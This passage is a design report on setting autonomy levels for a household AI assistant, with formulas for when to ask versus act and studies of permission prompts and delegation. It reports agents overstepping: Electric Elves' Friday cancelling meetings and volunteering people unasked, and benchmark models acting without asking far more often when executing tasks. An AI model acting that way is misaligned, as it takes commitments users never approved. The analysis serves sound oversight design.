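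*The Financial Concierge* avoids this problem with another exception. Its agent runs at 0.5 and doesn't move money, except to pay bills under standing instructions from designated accounts to designated payees. This is narrower than a limit on the amount. If the assistant mistook a $190 invoice from an unknown company for a subscription renewal, James's $200 limit would let the payment through, but a standing instruction wouldn't, because the company isn't a designated payee. James can get the same protection by adding one of BlueMirror's sample conditions, "escalate any new vendor".

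The amount also has to be set for each user. BlueMirror contrasts someone living on $1,847 a month with someone whose pension pays $4,200. A $200 bill takes about 11 percent of the first person's monthly income and 5 percent of the second's. A modifier of -0.2 can't account for that difference.

James's scheme also fits people whose confidence doesn't follow the usual ranking of risks. He wants help with taxes, control over medical decisions and no questions about groceries. A retired tax lawyer might want the reverse. But James gives up having a single control for all domains. If he feels overwhelmed one week and wants to approve every action himself, he has to change each domain separately, unless the designer adds a temporary "ask me about everything" button.

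A designer could also keep the base setting and use only caps. For example, the caps could equal the 0.7 results for the three riskier domains (0.4 for healthcare, 0.3 for legal and 0.5 for finance), with no cap on entertainment. At a base setting of 0.4, the level is 0.3 for legal and 0.4 for the other three domains. The cautious person gets the advice she asked for in healthcare, and the assistant no longer acts ahead of her in entertainment. At a base setting of 1.0, the three riskier domains are at their caps and entertainment is at 1.0. However, everyone with a base setting of 0.4 or higher has the same healthcare level, so an enthusiastic user can only get more by overriding the cap. Caps are easier to explain than modifiers ("in healthcare it will never do more than advise") and seem to give better results for cautious people.

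Rules for each type of action are the most exact design. They can treat reminders differently from refills, and a bill from a known electricity company differently from a stranger's invoice. BlueMirror already keeps its record of past decisions this way, so fifty successful appointment bookings give the assistant no precedent for choosing an insurance plan. But the list soon becomes too long for a new user to fill in, and users make mistakes when they grant permissions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary assistant to share their data, and they often allowed too much or too little.

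The designer should write most of the action rules, and the person should change the few she disagrees with. Anything without a rule can use the base setting and the domain's cap. The domain level then covers the actions nobody listed, and it can be cautious because reminders and regular bills have their own rules.

### Actions that belong to two domains

The fallback still requires knowing which domain an action belongs to. Suppose Margaret's cardiologist sends a bill for $45. At a base setting of 0.7, the label makes no difference, since healthcare (0.4) and finance (0.5) both round down to Advisory. At 0.8, if the bill is labeled healthcare (0.5), the assistant asks Margaret. If it is labeled finance (0.6), the assistant pays it, provided bills from this clinic fit a pattern she has approved.

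An obvious safe rule is to use the lowest level among all the domains that an action touches. If D is the set of those domains:

effective level of the action = min of e(d) for d in D

Under this rule, adding a domain to D can lower the result or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. So when it's unclear whether a purchase is medical, the software can add the healthcare label, and the worst outcome is a needless question. With a single label, a mistake can make the modifier too high or too low, by the difference between the right label's modifier and the wrong one's. For example, a free trial of a streaming service that later charges $14 a month would get 0.9 as entertainment and 0.5 as a financial commitment.

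But the rule goes wrong on ordinary purchases. A $14 cinema ticket costs money, so it also counts as finance, and its level drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The same happens to everything else Margaret pays for, so the higher entertainment level would apply only to free things. Buying the ticket online probably also means accepting terms and conditions. If that counts as legal, the level drops to 0.3 and the assistant isn't even allowed to recommend the film. The cardiologist's bill raises a milder problem. The visit is over and paying for it involves no medical decision, but the lowest-level rule makes the assistant ask because the bill came from a doctor.

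BlueMirror has a stricter rule, which sends any action that crosses domain boundaries to Recommend and Wait. The low-sodium grocery order, BlueMirror's own example of domains working well together, breaks that rule. In *The Thirteen*, the assistant swaps the canned soups for low-sodium ones without asking Margaret, and also adjusts her grocery budget without asking, because the new items cost about 12 percent more. BlueMirror also argues that with only five domains, every interaction would cross a boundary. Dividing the same activities into thirteen domains can't make crossings rarer, so under this rule Margaret would have to approve nearly everything.

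A better test is whether the action makes a new decision in a domain or only carries out one that somebody has already made. Swapping the soup carries out the doctor's decision to reduce her sodium, so the order counts as shopping. If the assistant had concluded from her blood pressure readings that she should eat less salt, the same order would include a health decision and should get the healthcare level. By this test, the cinema ticket counts as entertainment if it fits within a spending limit she has set, and the cardiologist's bill counts as finance.

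The test takes some care to apply. Margaret takes an ACE inhibitor, and many salt substitutes contain potassium, which can be dangerous for people on these drugs. Adding a salt substitute to the order is therefore a new medical choice, even though it might look like carrying out the doctor's instruction. The designer needs a list of products that always count as healthcare, and the lowest-level rule is still the right fallback for unclear cases.

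Some financial choices need the lower level because they affect other domains. In one of BlueMirror's examples, David, a retiree, considers $18,000 of consulting work. The income would raise his Medicare premium by $69 a month, or $828 a year. An assistant that accepted the work as a routine earning decision would raise his health costs without telling him. In cases like this, the person needs to see the consequence before the assistant acts.

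BlueMirror's *When Agents Disagree* instead resolves conflicts between domains by ranking priorities in five tiers, from highest to lowest: safety, health maintenance, the person's explicit preference, goals such as earning and social life, and routine upkeep. The ranking determines which recommendation wins. For example, low-sodium soup beats a cheaper grocery bill because health maintenance ranks above saving money. The ranking doesn't determine whether the assistant may place the order without asking, so a product that uses one still needs a rule about permission. BlueMirror also contradicts itself, stating first that an explicit preference doesn't override health maintenance and later that Margaret can override every tier except safety. It's therefore unclear whether she can have the ordinary soup if she asks for it.

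### What people want in each domain

The modifiers are based on the assumption that people want less automation when more is at stake. Some survey evidence is relevant to this assumption, but none of it tests BlueMirror's numbers.

The largest study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), is about paid work. Its database, WORKBank, is built from the answers of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations, collected between January and May 2025. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, on a scale from 1 to 5, by how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of all tasks and for 17.1 percent of those in arts, design and media.

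So the field of work makes a large difference, but it doesn't fully determine which tasks workers want automated. Even in arts, design and media, workers favoured automating about one task in six. Some said in recorded answers that they would welcome help with repetitive workflow but wanted no AI in the creative work itself. A single modifier for the whole field would misrepresent their preferences, just as a single modifier for healthcare misrepresents Margaret's.

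The workers also rated each task on Stanford's Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1 (the AI handles the task alone) to H5 (the AI can't function without continuous human involvement). H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks for what was technically feasible. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5 percent of tasks, the same amount on 26.9 percent, and less on about a quarter.

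These results are weaker evidence of what workers want than they appear. Workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, which is partly a judgment about what AI can do. Those who had only seen the systems of early 2025 may have chosen H3 because they doubted that AI could do the task alone. The automation question is the better guide to preferences because workers were told to assume that it could.

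*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 everyday tasks in nine domains. Each person saw one randomly chosen task per domain and rated how much of it an AI system should do, from none to all. People wanted to delegate more in communication and travel, and less in physical health, mental health and work. This supports a negative modifier for healthcare. The survey did not cover law or entertainment.

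It is still unclear whether users' preferences vary more by domain or by task. Wheeler and colleagues describe preferences as task-dependent, but they had fewer than 60 answers per task on average and consider comparisons between individual tasks underpowered. They also chose tasks to cover common activities, without systematically varying properties such as risk or reversibility. A better test would ask the same people how much autonomy they want an assistant to have over medication reminders, refills and dose changes, and over equally varied tasks in finance and entertainment. It would then compare how much the answers vary within each domain with how much they vary between domains.

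Context may matter as much as either. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people's decisions about sharing data in areas such as health, finance and entertainment depended on the context in which the assistant would share it, but people were fairly consistent within a context and often agreed with one another. A model without access to a person's earlier decisions predicted 66.9 percent of their decisions correctly, and the full model, which learned from those earlier decisions, predicted 85.1 percent. These figures apply only loosely to an autonomy dial, since permission to read a card number doesn't include permission to spend money. Still, they suggest that defaults based on other people's choices are a fair start but will often be wrong for a given person.

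The surveys also found a reason for refusing automation that is unrelated to risk. Workers in WORKBank were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of -0.28), and in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it. *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives a philosophical version of this concern, arguing that people govern themselves within particular domains, through skills and values specific to each, and that AI support can erode both over time.

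BlueMirror's modifiers don't account for whether people enjoy doing a task themselves. Margaret teaches Japanese cooking, so she may well want to plan her own meals even though a bad dinner does no harm. Someone who loves films may enjoy choosing them and not want an assistant set to 0.9. When setting up the dial, the system could ask users which tasks they would miss doing, and leave those to them regardless of the modifier.

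## Decide when to act and when to ask

The effective level and the rules for particular actions settle most cases in advance, but not all, because the same type of action can be harmless on one day and a mistake on another. A grocery order, for instance, may include a substitute that Margaret merely dislikes or one that she is allergic to. So the assistant also needs a way to decide, just before it acts, whether to ask for approval.

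### BlueMirror's escalation rules

BlueMirror sorts decisions into five escalation levels, which are separate from the six levels on the dial. For each escalation level, it describes what happens if the assistant applies that level to the wrong action, and how to recover.

| Level | What the assistant does | Examples | What can go wrong | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully automated | Acts without telling her | Room temperature, routine calendar updates | She didn't want it, and nobody asked | Undo it, log the error, adjust the threshold for that type of action |
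| 2. Act and Notify | Acts, then tells her by the end of the day | Medication refill, grocery substitution | She would have decided differently, but it is already under way | Reverse it if possible, and move that type of action to Level 3 |
| 3. Recommend and Wait | Recommends, and acts only if she approves | Changing a Medicare plan, booking a specialist | She misses an opportunity because the assistant waited | A timeout |
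| 4. Present and Defer | Gives information with no recommendation | Planning a move between care settings, delicate family decisions | She wanted guidance | Recommend something if she asks |
| 5. Emergency | Acts at once and alerts her emergency contacts | A fall with no response | False alarm | Reassure her, find the cause, adjust the threshold |

Planning the recovery in advance is sensible, since no set of rules will put every action at the right level. The numbering is more of a problem, because Margaret has more and more say from Level 1 to Level 4 but none at Level 5. If a programmer wrote "when in doubt, go up one level", the assistant could alert her emergency contacts because it was unsure about a care plan. Emergencies should have a separate rule with its own triggers.

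Margaret can move a type of action to another level. If she wants the assistant to ask before it books anything with a particular doctor, those bookings move from Level 2 to Level 3. In another of BlueMirror's examples, she is tired of being asked about grocery substitutions, so the substitutions move from Level 3 to Level 1, although they start at Level 2 in BlueMirror's own list. She can't change Level 5, so the assistant will act in a life-threatening situation even if she has told it to stop bothering her about her blood pressure.

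A small language model with 100 million parameters chooses the level using five criteria. Reversible actions can go ahead, but irreversible ones escalate by default. Higher stakes favour asking. A record of similar decisions that satisfied Margaret favours acting, while a new situation favours asking. The fourth criterion is the domain modifier, and the fifth is Margaret's cognitive state, since she may need fewer and simpler questions on a difficult day.

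BlueMirror doesn't explain how the model weighs these criteria against one another, and they will often conflict. If the shop offers a brand of crackers that Margaret has never bought, the low stakes favour buying them and the lack of precedent favours asking. A $2,000 transfer that she has approved every month for three years has a clear precedent, but the stakes are still a reason to ask. The designer needs a common unit for comparing the criteria.

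### The cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

Expected loss can serve as that unit. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that used each email a user opened to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

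Horvitz starts by comparing action with inaction. Let B be what the user gains from an action she wanted, and C what she loses from one she didn't want. His equations then make acting the better choice when the probability that she wants the action is above this threshold:

p* = C / (B + C)

If an unwanted calendar window annoys her four times as much as a wanted one helps her, the threshold is 80 percent. It rises when she is concentrating on something else, because the interruption bothers her more, and falls when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if she has to do the work herself.

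Asking is a third option. A question usually bothers her less than an unwanted action would, but it is slower than acting when she does want the action. This gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. LookOut let users set both thresholds, so it already had a kind of autonomy dial, with two numbers instead of one.

Horvitz puts everything about a question into a single value for asking. With approval requests it helps to separate the cost of the interruption from the chance that the person notices a mistake. The following formula is an original adaptation of his approach, and neither Horvitz nor BlueMirror states it in this form. Let:

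- q be the chance that the action is unwanted
- L be the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead
- c be the cost of asking
- r be the share of unwanted actions that the person stops when asked

If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is qL. If it asks, the question costs c, and the unwanted actions that she fails to stop still cost (1 - r)qL. Asking is better when c + (1 - r)qL is less than qL, which simplifies to:

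rqL > c, or q > c / (rL)

Suppose that Margaret would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption and that she catches every mistake, so r = 1. For a grocery swap that would waste $5, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that she doesn't want the swap is above 10 percent. For a $2,000 payment that she couldn't get back, it should ask whenever the chance is above 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000.

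BlueMirror's criteria all fit into this formula. Stakes and reversibility both affect L, because if Margaret can undo an action, she loses only the time and effort of undoing it. Precedent affects q. The domain gives a rough idea of L when nobody has estimated it for the specific action, and her cognitive state affects c and r. If there is a 20 percent chance that she'll dislike $2 crackers, the expected loss is 40 cents, so the assistant should buy them without asking.

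The monthly transfer shows a limit of the method. After 36 approvals, the assistant has good reason to think q is low, but it can't know that q is below one in 4,000. To be 95 percent confident of that, it would need about 12,000 payments in a row without a mistake, whereas about 30 successful swaps are enough for the 10 percent threshold. For large payments that she can't reverse, the assistant should therefore ask every time, whatever its estimate of q, unless she has already approved the payment through a standing instruction.

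The formula also leaves out two downsides of asking. An action may lose value while the assistant waits, and Margaret may mistakenly refuse something she would have wanted. Adding either would raise the threshold.

### How often people stop a dangerous action

It is far too generous to assume that Margaret catches every mistake. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, a coding agent that asks programmers for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

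Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would run nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The share who stopped it was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

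There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had less to lose than in their own projects, though knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The decline over long sessions could partly reflect differences between testers, since people who click through quickly see more prompts. The results also may not apply to other users and tasks, such as a seventy-three-year-old checking a pharmacy bill.

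The 13.6 percent figure shows that r can be far below 1, but it isn't an estimate of the share of mistakes Margaret would catch. The table shows how likely an unwanted action must be before asking is worthwhile, with c still at 50 cents.

| Share of mistakes caught | $5 grocery swap | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.025% |
| 17%, as early in a session | 59% | 0.15% |
| 13.6%, as for all testers | 74% | 0.18% |
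| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | Never | 0.50% |

"Never" means the formula gives 200 percent, so asking isn't worthwhile even when Margaret certainly doesn't want the swap, because she'll approve it without reading the question. This is reasonable for groceries. The assistant should stop asking about $5 swaps and make them easy to return.

The formula only compares acting alone with asking one particular question. A low r means that the question is a bad one, but the payment is equally risky whatever the value of r. So the table, despite how it may seem, is not a reason to give the assistant more freedom to send $2,000 on its own when people are less attentive. Suppose there is a 0.15 percent chance that the payment is wrong. The four options then have the following costs, with made-up figures for the last two.

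| Option | Assumptions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay without asking | None needed | $3.00 |
| Send an ordinary prompt | Costs $0.50, catches 13.6% of mistakes | $3.09 |
| Send a question that shows the payee, the amount and anything unusual | Costs $2.00, catches 90% | $2.30 |
| Leave the payment to Margaret | Costs her $1.00 of extra effort | $1.00 |

The formula is right to reject the ordinary prompt, which is the worst of the four options, but paying without asking is the second worst. A low r is therefore a reason to improve the question or leave the action to the person, and it never justifies the assistant acting alone when the stakes are high. The case against acting alone is stronger for someone who lives on $1,847 a month, because a single loss of $2,000 would hurt her more than 400 losses of $5. A designer can allow for this by setting an amount above which the assistant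 never pays on its own judgment.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent also suggests that questions do harm beyond the interruption. If Margaret has spent the morning approving crackers, she may approve the wrong payment in the afternoon or switch the questions off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code's users have used a mode that bypasses permission prompts or have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

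### Why adding a modifier can make sense

The formula can also help explain why a domain modifier should be added to the base setting, a question BlueMirror leaves open. A designer could just as well multiply the base setting by 0.5 in healthcare. The derivation below is original to this report.

Call the highest chance of an unwanted action that the assistant may accept without asking t. From the formula, t = c / (rL), and taking logarithms gives:

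log t = log c - log r - log L

If mistakes in one domain are typically ten times as harmful as in another, the logarithm of the error a user tolerates, log t, is lower there by the same amount for every user. So if the dial measures log t, adding a fixed modifier is the correct way to allow for higher stakes. The base setting then captures traits of the user, such as how much she minds questions and how well she checks, while the modifier captures the domain.

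As an illustration, suppose that every 0.2 on the dial multiplies the tolerated chance by ten, and that it reaches 100 percent at 1.0. With e as the effective level:

t = 10^(5(e - 1))

The table uses the modifiers from *The Human Agency Scale Summary* and a base setting of 0.7.

| Domain | Effective level | Tolerated chance of an unwanted action | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modifier | 0.7 | 3.2% | 1 |
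| Entertainment | 0.9 | 32% | 0.1 |
| Financial | 0.5 | 0.32% | 10 |
| Healthcare | 0.4 | 0.1% | 32 |
| Legal | 0.3 | 0.032% | 100 |

On the logarithmic dial, the healthcare modifier divides everyone's tolerance for error by 32. If the dial measured tolerated error directly, so that 0.7 meant 7 percent and 0.4 meant 4 percent, subtracting 0.3 for healthcare would take the first person from 7 to 4 percent and the second from 4 to 1 percent. The first person's tolerance would fall by less than half and the second's by three quarters, even though medical mistakes are no more dangerous for the second person.

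This gives the designer a way to check the modifiers. In the table, a legal mistake counts as a thousand times as bad as a mistake about entertainment. If that seems too high, the designer can choose a gentler scale, such as one where each 0.2 multiplies the tolerance by three. The same modifiers then make a legal mistake only 27 times as bad. A modifier of -0.4 has no definite meaning until the designer chooses a scale.

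The argument doesn't justify everything about the dial. A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so at 0.0 the formula would still let the assistant act if the chance of a mistake were below one in 100,000. Full Manual forbids all action, so it needs its own rule. The lower half of the dial also determines whether the assistant may volunteer a recommendation, which the formula doesn't cover.

### Fewer questions, and better ones

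Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval but only 3 percent of permission requests for single commands. This suggests that they read the plans, though not that they would catch 39 percent of dangerous ones, since a programmer may well reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Margaret would probably pay more attention to one message on Sunday listing the week's orders, bookings and bills than to fifteen prompts spread over the week.

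In a long task, the designer also has to decide at which points the agent should ask. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date, the hotel and taxi bookings will be wrong too, and a user who checks only at the end has to redo everything. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the kind of model that Horvitz used for single decisions to long tasks. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents, who typically checked the result, looked back for the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. The researchers then used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time.

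They then compared these intermediate checks with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time on average. The experiment didn't include a version that asked at every step, though one person in the preliminary study said they would rather do the work than check every step. The model also measures only time, which suits tasks that an agent can redo. But a household assistant can't take back a payment to a fraudster, so it should also stop before the first step that it can't reverse, even if the model would place the check later.

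An assistant can also ask only when something looks risky. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 450 people in the United States, recruited through the research website Prolific. Each participant provided real personal information, including things they wouldn't want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of travel plans with two relatives.

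Some participants had to approve every message before the agent sent it. Others approved only messages that a detector had flagged for potentially sensitive information, and the rest could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent had access to all of the participant's information, only the non-sensitive part, or none, which made nine conditions with 50 people in each.

People whose agent asked only about risky messages were less concerned about privacy and trusted the agent more than did people who approved every message. They also felt more in control, although they had made fewer decisions. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly in concern or trust from those who approved everything. Selective asking may also help people notice mistakes, since 68 percent of that group correctly identified leaks of private information, compared with 62 percent of those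 who approved every message and 58 percent of those who could only watch. But with about 150 people in each group, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The benefit depends on the detector's accuracy. Across 2,250 messages, it raised only three false alarms but missed 61 disclosures, and participants who didn't get a warning when they should have generally trusted the agent less. Each person spent only about 15 minutes in the study, so it can't show whether people would still read the occasional warning carefully after six months, which is what matters for Margaret.

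The assistant can sometimes avoid a question by looking for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person whose attention is limited. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the cost of asking. In one example, the agent asks at once if a question costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after six if it costs 60. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know which pasta sauce Margaret likes should check her past orders before asking her. Permission is different, because the assistant can know every fact about a payment and still need her approval.

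### Leaving the judgment to a language model

BlueMirror uses a model to estimate q and L for each action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how well ten current general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, decide when to act and when to ask. These models are much larger than BlueMirror's classifier. Each model saw 156 short scenarios with a proposed action, such as deleting a file or placing an order, and could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios included 48 pairs designed to differ in only one feature.

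Every model acted less often when the user hadn't requested the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points. The models were less consistent about two of BlueMirror's main criteria, reversibility and stakes. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. The model that agreed most often with the human annotators didn't change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These numbers are rough because about half of the pairs for stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

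In a second test, the models carried out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than when it was only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. So a model that gives cautious answers about what an assistant should do may be much less cautious when acting as one.

There is also no agreed standard for the right answer. The three annotators, all computer science students, agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and Margaret might disagree with all three.

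The three models tested did far better on cases where an explicit policy determined the answer, scoring between 97.3 and 100 percent. This is another reason to write rules for particular actions, including a list of irreversible ones, and to use the model's judgment only for the rest.

### When nobody answers

Margaret may be asleep or at her cooking class when the assistant asks, so BlueMirror sets a timeout for each domain: four hours for routine healthcare questions, 24 hours for routine financial ones (four if the matter is urgent) and 48 hours for social ones. If she hasn't answered by then, the assistant leaves things as they are, so it doesn't change the appointment or send the money. In an emergency it doesn't wait.

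A research group at the University of Southern California used a system, Electric Elves, in which a timeout led to action instead. From June to December 2000, ten of the group's members each had a software agent called Friday. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch.

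In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and which decisions to leave to the user. When it left a decision to him, it waited for as long as he took to reply, while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a time limit, so that after five minutes without an answer, Friday decided by itself. This caused some memorable failures:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
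- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

The researchers concluded that a single choice between asking and acting was too rigid. In the new version, Friday planned a sequence of steps, which could include asking the user, deciding for itself if he didn't reply, or postponing the meeting to give him more time. To compare sequences, it estimated how good its own decision and the user's would be, how likely he was to answer by a given time, and how disruptive it would be to keep people waiting or move the meeting. In one calculation for a small meeting, deciding alone had an expected value of 14.8, compared with -277 for asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 for asking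 first but deciding alone if no answer came.

The calculation now penalized each of the earlier failures. A wrong cancellation had a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The system effectively ruled out moving the same meeting four times, and a single long delay scored better than many short ones. Users could also add absolute rules, and some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime.

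Friday monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the serious mistakes recurred after the change, and that the remaining errors were mostly questions Friday asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but they were evaluating their own system in their own office, and they had designed the new version after seeing how the old one failed. Friday also had side effects. Some people started arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting, and users felt they had less privacy because Friday posted their location on a web page. In the team's retrospective, *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons, alongside adjustable autonomy.

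BlueMirror's timeouts would have prevented the cancellation of the research meeting, because the user's silence never leads to a new commitment. But they don't solve the problem with the first version of Friday, where waiting could also do harm. BlueMirror names the timeout as the remedy when Margaret misses an opportunity because the assistant waited for her approval, but the timeout ends in no action, so she still misses it.

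Doing nothing is also unsafe when the current state can't last. Suppose Margaret has nine tablets left and her usual pharmacy is out of stock. The assistant recommends another pharmacy, and she doesn't reply within four hours. Under BlueMirror's default, the assistant keeps the current pharmacy, and if nothing else happens, she will run out in nine days.

A sequence like Friday's would handle this better. The assistant could ask Margaret on the first day and again, by phone, on the third. Meanwhile, it could ask the second pharmacy to reserve the tablets, which commits her to nothing. If she still hadn't answered by the fifth day, it could contact Lauren, provided Margaret had agreed beforehand. The assistant would never have to change pharmacies without approval, and there would still be four days left to sort things out.

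## Decide who may set and change the level

The plan for Margaret's tablets depended on her agreeing beforehand that the assistant could contact Lauren. Suppose Lauren tells the assistant to use the other pharmacy and adds that it should handle such things on its own from now on. The first instruction approves one action, while the second raises her mother's healthcare level. The designer has to decide in advance whether Lauren may give either instruction.

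At least six parties can have a claim over an assistant's level.

| Party | Basis of the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The assistant acts in her name, usually with her money | Margaret wants only advice about money |
| Developer | It built the assistant and knows where it fails | BlueMirror rules out 1.0 in healthcare |
| Business deploying the assistant | It answers to its customers for the service | A home care agency switches off payments for all its clients |
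| Employer | It owns the accounts and data, and bears the losses | A company forbids its coding agents to publish code |
| Carer or legal representative | She helps the user, or has legal authority to decide for her | Lauren, if Margaret gives her a power of attorney |
| The law | It protects the user and other people | Utah decides who may renew a prescription |

Paying for the assistant doesn't entitle someone to set its autonomy level. If Lauren pays the subscription, she can cancel it, but that shouldn't give her a say over her mother's savings.

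### The lowest limit applies

A simple way to combine these claims is to let each party lower the level wherever it has authority, and let nobody raise it above another party's limit. Let u be the level the user has chosen for a domain, either through her base setting and the modifier or through an override. If the other parties with authority in that domain set the limits l₁ to lₙ, then:

effective level = min(u, l₁, l₂, …, lₙ)

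A party that has set no limit counts as 1.0. The developer's cap is now one limit among several.

To test the rule on Margaret's household, suppose she has set an override of 0.8 for money so that the assistant pays her bills. After a caller nearly tricks her out of some savings, she gives Lauren the right to lower that level, and Lauren sets it to 0.4.

| | Money | Healthcare | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
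| Margaret | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| BlueMirror (highest named level it allows) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Lauren | 0.4 | No authority | No authority |
| Effective level | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The results seem right. Lauren can protect the savings but can't interfere with the films, and if she asks for 0.8 in healthcare, nothing changes. Approving a single action is a separate power from setting the level. Margaret's brother can let the heating technician in on Wednesday without changing the level for the home. Lauren's choice of pharmacy would also count if Margaret had made her an approver for refills.

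The rule has two weaknesses. First, Lauren could set the money level to 0.0, and the assistant would stop telling Margaret about late bills. Other parties should be able to stop the assistant from acting but not from informing her, so their limits should go no lower than 0.2. Second, payments under a standing instruction go ahead whatever the level is, so Lauren's 0.4 wouldn't stop a monthly payment to the fraudster if Margaret had already authorised it.

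The designer can fix the second problem by combining lists of actions instead of numbers. The assistant may then take an action without approval only if every party's list permits it. When all the parties choose from the same nested levels, this gives the same answer as the lowest number:

P(a) ∩ P(b) = P(min(a, b))

The lists also work where no number would. Lauren can strike out one payee and leave the electricity bill alone.

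### A workplace case

ExxonMobil limits its agents in a similar way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates each agent from C1 to C5 for what it is technically able to do, and from A1 to A5 for how much autonomy the company allows it. At A1 the agent runs only when someone calls it, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval unless the company can reverse them or limit the damage. At A4 it works towards a goal without approval for each step, and at A5 it runs by itself within preset policies.

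The capability rating sets the highest level the company may consider, so a C3 agent can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application.

The company has deployed two systems one level below what they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable of A4 but runs at A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases show that the framework is effective, but they report no error rates with or without it.

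Treating capability as an upper limit on autonomy also seems wrong for very simple systems. A program that orders Margaret's tablets on the first of each month does no reasoning or planning, so it would presumably rate C1. It could then run only when she called it, even though it may well be safer to leave unattended than a more capable agent.

Under the lowest-limit rule, an engineer who wants the data agent to run at A4 gets A3, the most the company allows, while one who prefers A2 gets A2. Letting the engineer choose the lower level is harder to defend than letting Margaret do so at home, where the money is hers. The data belong to the company, which may reasonably object if an employee insists on doing every repair by hand.

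A useful principle from Zheng and colleagues is that no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. If the company overrules a cautious engineer, it should accept responsibility for what the agent does at the higher level. The engineer should still be able to stop an individual action she thinks is dangerous.

### How developers divide the authority now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from. The current order dates from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system rules come next and can vary with the product or the user's age, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and the context alone can be enough to set one aside. Web pages,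 quoted text and tool output have no authority by default, so an email claiming that Margaret has raised her spending limit shouldn't raise it.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI still sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what OpenAI and the developer allow. The commentator thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

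A ranking and a lowest-limit rule give the same result when the higher-ranked party is more cautious, but may not when the lower-ranked party is. For example, if a developer tells the assistant to send messages without asking and the user tells it to ask first, the assistant would send them without asking under the ranking alone, but would ask first under the lowest-limit rule.

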